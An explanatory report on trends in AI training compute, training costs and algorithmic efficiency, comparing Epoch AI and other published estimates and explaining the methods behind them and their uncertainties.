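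Like GPT-5, some other models near the top were small. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. That implies growth of less than 1.6 times a year for those models. The fivefold trend follows the largest models, which are not always the best. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any other model.

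Grok 4 was slightly below the trend. It used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, which gives growth of 3.9 times a year. At fivefold annual growth, a run would have used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. The estimate for Grok 4 could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, so this difference means little.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that growth would resume. It estimated that developers had been scaling up post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Developers could then no longer improve models by scaling up post-training without substantially raising total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but acknowledged that a lack of good training data could prevent this.

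The part of the prediction about chips has come true. OpenAI's estimated computing power rose to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about a fifth of it for three months. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest data center, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, a site that size could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days.

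It is much less clear whether anyone has done such a run. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but Epoch AI's public summaries give no estimate for it or for any other closed model of that year. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, but it has not fully updated the summary that says so. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

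Even so, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same fivefold annual rate. Epoch AI also reports that the trend has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. If the count starts in January 2020, fivefold growth would reach 10,000 after 5.7 years, around September 2025, and about 60,000 by November 2026. The reported factor is rounded, but it suggests that the trend line includes little or no data from 2026.

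The missing year affects the average growth rate. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the training compute of the largest language model grew about 4.3-fold a year. If no model had exceeded Grok 4 by November 2026, the average since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.2-fold. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have required a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so a run that large was possible but would have used most of the capacity of even the richest developers.

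Epoch AI's own staff did not all expect growth to return to trend quickly. Josh You, one of its data analysts, told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. At fivefold growth from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025. If it reached that size only in January 2027, growth over those 18 months would have been about 1.6 times a year. (You was describing pre-training alone, so total training compute could have passed 10²⁷ FLOP earlier.)

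Forecasts of the number of very large models have become hard to check for the same reason. Epoch AI projected from earlier trends that there would be about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The database edition on *Power & grid demand* contains 3,545 models, but only three have estimates above that level. Many more models may exceed it but have no estimate.

### What counts as training compute

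Post-training used to take so little compute that it hardly mattered whether analysts included it, but now it can be a large part of the total. Epoch AI's database counts pre-training in a model's training compute but records fine-tuning (additional training on an existing model) in a separate column. Two analysts could therefore get quite different totals for the same reasoning model, depending on whether they treat its reinforcement learning as main training or fine-tuning.

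Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. The model spends much of the time generating answers for the training procedure to score, which uses chips less efficiently than learning from existing text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training on a slower version of the H100 and only 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends half its chip-hours on pre-training at 40 percent utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10 percent. The average is 25 percent, so an outsider who assumes 40 percent throughout will overestimate the compute by 60 percent.

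This change also weakens one of Epoch AI's reasons for excluding the two AlphaGo systems from its preferred estimate of the older trend. Most of those systems' compute went into simulated games that produced training data. That was unusual in 2017, but reasoning models now generate much of their own training material too.

Training on data from other models raises a similar problem. A company can train a large model, use it to write examples and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model's final run may use little compute even though it depends on a run that used much more. Epoch AI asks whether the total should then include the larger model's training, and there is no agreed answer. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a larger model was used unless the company tells them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company did not use a larger or more expensive model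 to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The larger model may belong to a competitor. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Counting Claude's training compute as part of MiniMax's would be unreasonable, but ignoring it would understate the compute MiniMax's models needed.

### Final runs and research

A final run also accounts for only a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research and development (R&D). Before that run, the company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies.

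| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The total for OpenAI comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so part of it is a projection. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to an estimated $2 billion for research. The documents listed $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years. If OpenAI was spreading it over four, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7 percent of it.

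MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These totals are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from listing documents, although Z.ai's includes only computing services it bought from others. The cost of the final runs is still an estimate. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimate comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent.

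These are shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs and waiting time, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Still, none of these corrections would make final runs the majority at OpenAI.

A developer can use far more compute overall while its final training runs shrink. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Anyone using final runs to measure all the compute behind AI progress would have seen a decline in 2025, when the total was probably rising.

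### Training cost

Estimates of how fast training costs grow also vary. Epoch AI currently puts growth at 3.5x per year, while another commonly quoted estimate is 2.4x per year since 2016.

The higher rate of cost growth fits compute growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly gain in computing per dollar include 35 percent and 49 percent, which imply that costs grew 3.7-fold or 3.4-fold a year (5 divided by 1.35 or 1.49). Cost growth of 2.4-fold a year would imply compute growth of 3.2-fold to 3.6-fold. However, chip-hours per training run have grown about 2.6-fold a year since 2018, so a rate near 2.4 is also plausible for the longer period if the price of a chip-hour stayed roughly constant. The two rates probably differ mainly because they cover different years and models.

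Few developers publish what a training run cost, so most cost figures are compute estimates multiplied by a price. Epoch AI calculated Grok 4's cost both from the rental price of H100s and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got $490 million each time. The agreement is evidence for the prices but not for the size of the run, because both calculations use the same 246 million chip-hours.

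Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 training run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The assumed rental price varies only twofold, from $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so most of the ninefold range in cost comes from uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk". It also requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute they used in technical documentation for regulators. They do not have to publish this documentation, so it may not improve public estimates.

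Determining whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold takes a more accurate estimate than measuring a growth trend does. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently say were below it. One close case is Inflection-2.5, a 2024 model whose developer said it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed it at 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because it outperformed an earlier model for which the developer had reported that much. The difference is less than 20 percent, too small to see on a chart of the trend, but it could decide whether the extra duties apply.

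More models will probably pass the threshold each year, because training runs are growing and the threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, up from about 30 in April 2025. The EU's AI Office can change the threshold, and the count may include models that the law doesn't cover, such as those available only in China.

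## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Analysts infer algorithmic efficiency from each model's release date, training compute and capability, because nobody records it directly. Release dates are public, but the other two are usually estimates.

An error in a model's estimated training compute causes a proportional error in its estimated efficiency. If a new model used twice as much compute as an analyst believes, its calculated efficiency gain over older models is twice the true gain. Errors for closed models can be much larger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relied on the website LifeArchitect.ai for such models, and its compute figure for GPT-4.5 is about ten times Epoch AI's later estimate.

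Most tests of AI models are useful for only a few years, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked for this by comparing tests whose results leading developers publish with tests they ignore. Models seemed more capable on the publicized tests by about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

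Experiments would give firmer answers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which researchers rebuilt published image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. A similar experiment with the largest language models could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most estimates are observational, meaning they rely on whatever models companies happened to release.

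### Adding time to a scaling law

The best-known estimate is that of Ho and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as it gets larger and trains on more text, and added the passage of time:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and Y is the publication date, counted from a reference date Y₀. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. A, B, α and β are constants. The new terms, a and b, measure how fast the two kinds of error shrink each year when N and D stay the same.

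A year of progress then has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(a/α) and the amount of training text, D, by e^(b/β). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a/α + b/β) years.

To fit the formula, the researchers collected results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the necessary details. The losses come from WikiText and Penn Treebank, text datasets that researchers have used for many years, so old and new models can be compared. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. The version they chose omits E because the data were too poor to estimate it.

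In the first version of the paper, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the 2.7 to 3.

The version published at the NeurIPS conference keeps a central estimate of about eight months for the halving time but widens the interval to between 2 and 22 months, which equals efficiency gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the change to updated data. The highest annual gain is very sensitive to rounding. The main text gives the shortest halving time as 1.7 months instead of 2, which would mean a gain of 133 times a year. Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest rates in their interval.

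The central rate implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given loss about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. This cumulative gain is an extrapolation, as no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. That doesn't refute the estimate, because researchers in 2014 did not train language models with enormous amounts of compute, so there is no such model to compare with a recent one that needed far less.

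The researchers also tested whether the pace changed by estimating separate rates before and after cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after each cutoff, though usually only slightly, and there are too few data to detect a modest acceleration. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### The cheapest model to reach a score

A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) does this for models released from 2023 to 2025, using compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope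 of the line gives the yearly gain at that score.

The slopes differ greatly between scores, with the compute needed falling 2.1-fold a year at a score of 50 and about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45. Most of the lines pass through only five to eight models. The median gain is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he considers most informative is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

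One reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were largely responsible for the result. Many people think the developers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. The next model to match either one would then look remarkably efficient, even if its algorithms were ordinary. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but thought the drop was large for such a small change in the data.

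The score level of 45 affects the weighted average more than either model does. Leaving it out lowers the average from 57 to about 25. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, a gap too large to be a week of algorithmic progress. The slope at that score stays extremely steep even without Grok 3, but all the models on the line came out within seven months, which is too short a period to estimate a yearly rate. The median is therefore a safer summary of these data.

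Scher distinguishes catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic improvements raise the highest capability developers can reach. He does not claim that algorithms improve the most advanced models 16-fold or 60-fold a year. Catching up is easier to measure because both models being compared exist. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well an older method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it.

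Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because once a capable model exists, other developers know that the goal is achievable and can train smaller models on its answers. But an extra unit of compute may add less capability at the frontier. If so, a given improvement in algorithms would replace more compute there.

A large gain in training efficiency can come with a higher cost of running the model, as it did with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, although it took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train instead of 8.6 × 10²⁴. That is an 11-fold saving, or about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so running it through the whole index costs an estimated $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Because of this 11-fold increase, a customer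 who pays for each answer may see no gain in efficiency.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 65.9 in September 2025. He also predicted that a year later the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much, with an 80 percent range from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic of his method predicted 3 × 10²³, about one-thirteenth. Their predictions were similar, and they disagreed mainly about how much of such a drop to call algorithmic progress.

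### Several answers from one dataset

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It then relates capability to compute with this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. On average, k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improved each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

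This result depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using each family alone gives an efficiency gain of 5 times a year for the original Llama, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is the highest because that family has the lowest k, meaning extra compute adds less capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the observed improvement. With the statistical error for each family included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

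The researchers also tried other methods on much the same data. When they estimated k from all models at once, the gain was 2.7 times a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 6.5). They consider this too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the method attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. A standard regression on compute and release date gave 20 times a year (interval 7 to 40), but it does not separate the effects of compute and algorithms well because the two improved together.

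Their version of the lowest-compute-model method gave a median efficiency gain of 10 times a year, with results from 2 to 400 times. The method can be very inaccurate over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, by the researchers' estimate, used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million.

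The researchers trust their sixfold estimate most. Scher finds that odd because the cheapest-model results draw on more models than the 12 Llamas. Neither method has enough data to settle the matter, and defensible choices applied to nearly the same models give estimates as far apart as 2.7 and 20.

### When better labs choose different amounts of compute

All these methods have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better algorithms, but developers may choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the results. The formula in Ho and colleagues treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. If more efficient developers systematically use more or less compute than others, the estimate will be wrong even with perfect data.

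Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score. Each year, two labs both quadruple their compute and make their algorithms four times as efficient. Their scores therefore rise by four points a year, two from compute and two from algorithms. Lab A's algorithms are always twice as efficient as Lab B's, but an analyst can see only scores, dates and compute.

If Lab A also uses 16 times as much compute, it scores five points higher than Lab B in any year. Four of those points come from compute and one from its better algorithms. The analyst attributes all five to the four doublings of compute and concludes that each doubling is worth 1.25 points. With compute doubling twice a year, the analyst credits it with 2.5 of the four points gained annually, leaving 1.5 for algorithms. At 1.25 points per doubling, the analyst estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves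 about 2.3 times a year, when it actually improves 4 times.

If Lab A instead uses a sixteenth of Lab B's compute, Lab B has four more doublings of compute but scores only three points higher. The analyst now estimates that each doubling adds 0.75 points, so compute explains 1.5 points a year and algorithms appear to explain the other 2.5. The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is then about 10 times a year.

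| Lab with better algorithms uses | Apparent value of a doubling (points) | Estimated yearly gain | True yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times as much compute | 1.25 | 2.3× | 4× |
| one-sixteenth as much compute | 0.75 | 10× | 4× |

Whitfill measured the bias in a simulation that used the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45 percent a year and varied the correlation between each developer's hidden quality and the size of its dataset. The method estimated growth of 16.5 percent when the correlation was 0.5 and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These three figures are continuous growth rates, equal to yearly multiples of about 1.6, 1.2 and 2.5. He warns that the exact size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

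Both directions are plausible. A company with excellent engineers may be good at both algorithms and collecting data. But a company with better algorithms can release a leading model with less compute than its rivals. Some models from 2025 look more like the second case. GPT-5, for example, performed about as well as Grok 4 with far less compute. If that pattern is common, recent estimates are too high.

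Weak evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is also too high. β, which measures how much extra text helps, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. A smaller β makes algorithms look better, and the ratio of the two values suggests that the study overstates the continuous growth rate by a factor of about nine. A gain of 3 times a year is a continuous rate of 110 percent, and a ninth of that is 12 percent, so the true gain would be about 1.13 times a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the 2024 study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

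Mertens and colleagues deal with part of the problem by giving each major developer its own efficiency level. They use scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models without reasoning training released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last thirds of the period. The midpoints of those thirds are about 20 months apart, so efficiency rose roughly 3.5-fold a year.

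All of that gain came between the first third and the middle third. Efficiency then stayed flat, so 3.5 is an average over a jump and a flat period. The result also depends on which developers the sample includes. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold over the same 20 months, or 1.6 times a year, and the data can't rule out that there was no gain.

Estimating a separate level for each developer doesn't remove the bias within a company. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company gives its most promising designs the most compute, the problem Whitfill describes remains. He suggests running experiments that assign compute at random, or finding events that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms.

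The same study also shows that catching up can be much faster than shared progress. From January 2023 to March 2025 at the latest, the compute that major developers needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, or at least 6-fold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or more than 60-fold a year. These figures include each company's private techniques and favor the luckiest or most specialized model, while the 3.5-fold rate covers only progress shared across the field.

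### What falling prices show

Prices can be used to estimate efficiency without knowing any model's training compute. In 2025, a group including Mertens and Thompson compared the cost of running models that reached a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When the group looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, it found that efficiency improved about 3-fold a year.

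Using open models helps separate efficiency gains from changes in profit margins. A company with a closed model can cut its price when a competitor appears, without any improvement in efficiency. Many companies can run the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. The method still assumes that margins on open models did not change much. If hosting companies cut prices below cost to win customers, the estimate of efficiency gains is too high.

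The efficiency estimate also depends on how much hardware improvement is factored out. Estimates of the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar range from about 26 to 49 percent. Using the highest rate instead of the lowest would reduce the efficiency estimate by about 15 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. However, these rates are for buying chips, and rental prices can rise for months.

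The price of running a whole test is a better measure than the price per token, because newer models often write many more tokens to reach an answer. Scher calculates that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year. The group's figures of 5- to 10-fold a year include the cost of the extra tokens.

### Do the estimates agree?

A 2026 Epoch AI review of the evidence by Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, lists another statistical estimate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a gain of 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. The table includes this estimate and the ones above, with halving times and gains over longer periods converted to yearly rates.

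| Source | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Scaling law with time terms, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Same method, updated data | about 3× | 1.5–64× (90% in the abstract) |
| Scher | Cheapest models, median | 16× | 2.1× to 30,000× across scores |
| Scher | Cheapest models, weighted average | 57× | same |
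| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Effect of compute from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| same | Effect of compute from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| same | Cheapest models, median | 10× | 2–400× across levels |
| same | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer levels, shared gains only | about 3.5× | none given |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
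| Mertens, Thompson and two others | Prices of open models, hardware gains removed | about 3× | none given |

Several of these estimates are close to 3, and some researchers treat this as confirmation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the rates from training compute and from prices agree, and pools them to set its baseline. It also acknowledges weaknesses in its sources, including a measured decline based on only two benchmarks and a few open models over a short time.

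But the two rates measure different things. Suppose a developer halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much text. Training compute doubles, while the cost of producing each token roughly halves. If the new model performs as well as the old one, the price method shows a twofold improvement and the training method shows a twofold loss. Developers with many customers have good reason to make this trade. The two rates could therefore differ widely even if both were measured perfectly, and a match between them is weak evidence that either is right.

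The other estimates near 3 don't measure the same quantity either. The 2024 study covers only pre-training through 2023. The rate of 3.5 from Mertens and colleagues leaves out each company's private advances, so total progress should be faster. The 2.7 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from a method that its authors believe gives too low a figure.

The estimates also share data and researchers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Scher and the price study all use data from Epoch AI, and two of the three use scores from Artificial Analysis. Thompson worked on the 2024 study, the study with developer levels and the price study. The 2024 study's data is the most independent, since most of its losses come from older research papers, but its interval is wide enough to be compatible with almost every other estimate in the table.

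Most of the evidence suggests that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 or more a year, but the rate of 1.6 among major developers and the possible ninefold bias make even that uncertain. The table gives no good reason to prefer a factor of 3 over 6 or 10 for recent models.

### Post-training and the current best guess

The largest gap in the evidence is post-training. Some of the newer estimates include part of its effect, because the models' test scores reflect it, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Epoch AI's review lists three attempts to put numbers on it:

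- A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues found that individual post-training techniques usually had the same effect as 5 to 30 times as much training compute.
- Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on tests of science and mathematics.
- Anthropic's safety policy gave an informal estimate of 3 times a year without explaining how the company reached it.

Only Anthropic's figure is a yearly rate. The others describe single improvements, and developers can't necessarily multiply them, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. A tenfold gain from reasoning would also be a poor basis for a trend unless similar inventions arrive regularly.

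Ho's best guess, counting all training including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though he says his guess might change from day to day. Multiplying 3 for pre-training by Anthropic's 3 for post-training gives 9, close to his figure, but he does not derive it that way. He argues partly that quite different approaches all point to rapid gains. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

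Scher's overall guess for catching up is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. He went below his weighted average because he also considered the earlier studies. The two guesses are compatible, but both are personal judgments based on overlapping evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. This matches the original interval from Ho and colleagues, converted to yearly gains, but not the wider interval of 2 to 50 times a year in the conference version. Readers who take the narrower range as a summary of current knowledge will think the rate is much better known than it is. Over three years, the wider range allows a total gain of 8-fold to 125,000-fold.

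Ho finds his central figure of a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to believe when he compares actual models. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have much in common.

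## What efficiency gains consist of, and whether effective compute is one quantity

A millionfold gain would be easier to assess if we knew which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to identify the inventions behind an earlier gain, the 22,000-fold one that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. They ran experiments on individual improvements and found that most saved little compute. Two appear to save far more in large training runs than in small ones, and those two make up most of the total.

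### Small gains from most improvements

The team used ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They retrained the model after each change and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

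| Newer component | What it replaces | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's internal values before each step | Rescaling them after each step | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula | Standard layer normalization | 1.09× |
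| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such savings together overstates the total. The team also built a "retro" transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, by reverting four components at once. Judging by the individual savings, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. (Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7.) The team suspects that old components work badly among new ones, so testing an old component in a modern model overstates the gain from its replacement.

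Gundlach and colleagues relied on published estimates for improvements that are hard to test in small models: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.68 for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and at most 3 for better data. The changes they measured themselves, including the switch to transformers, gave a combined saving of 7.9-fold. Multiplying all these factors gives a saving of about 80-fold for small models, far below 22,000-fold.

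### Two improvements that grow with scale

Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one piece at a time and carry forward a running summary. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, the largest with 20.5 million and 29 million parameters, and gave both the same amount of tuning. They estimated that no amount of training could bring the loss below 1.9, so they subtracted 1.9 from every loss.

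The remaining loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To cut it by 10 percent, a transformer therefore needs about 3.1 times as much compute and an LSTM about 4.8 times as much. These exponents imply that the transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time its compute rises tenfold. The modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the newer components gave a roughly constant advantage across the sizes the team tested.

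The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for extra parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers attributed the earlier advice partly to the small models it was based on. Following it wasted little compute at that size, but the waste grew with the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting it using the scaling formulas instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

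The team first published in November 2025 and has since revised its figures.

| Quantity | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 (about 10¹⁵ FLOP) | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Same gain at a loss of 4.4 (about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP) | 26× | 29× |
| Same gain at 2017 compute levels, extrapolated | 91× | 77× |
| Total gain at 2023 compute levels (1.3 × 10²² FLOP), extrapolated | 6,930× | 3,360× |
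| Share of the 2023 total from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

In the revised version, the switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352 to the 2023 total, Chinchilla scaling contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6. The shares in the table use logarithms because the gains multiply.

Epoch AI's review gives a much larger figure, over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. It comes from the first version, which extended the calculation to 2025, and it covers every improvement in the study. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for nearly 10.

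### How far the experiments reach

Ho objects that this extrapolation goes much too far. In the first version, the transformer experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷. 10²³ FLOP is therefore five orders of magnitude above the largest transformer run and more than six above the largest LSTM run, and the dependence on scale might be different at larger scales.

A small error in the slopes can change the answer a great deal. If the true exponent for LSTMs were −0.072 instead of −0.067, the transformer's advantage would grow 56-fold instead of 213-fold over a millionfold increase in the transformer's compute. The paper's sensitivity checks produce totals from 485 to 35,860 under one set of assumptions and from 17 to 2.16 million under another. The revision is also a reason for caution, because the gains measured in small models went up while the extrapolated total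 for 2023 fell by half.

Such an error is more likely in the LSTM results. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Just turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training, cut a small LSTM's loss substantially, from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings for larger LSTMs might narrow the gap further.

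Some outside evidence supports the result at moderate scales. The extrapolated 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels is close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attributed to the same switch, and somewhat above the 20- to 50-fold that Sanderson and colleagues estimated for about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first version's transformer exponent also matched the one in an independent study that split text the same way. An older study found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs in speech models. But other researchers compared different architectures and found little change in the exponents.

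The transformer's advantage therefore probably grows with compute, but estimates of its size at 10²² FLOP or above are little better than guesses. A direct test would require training an LSTM with that much compute, which no company would consider worth the money.

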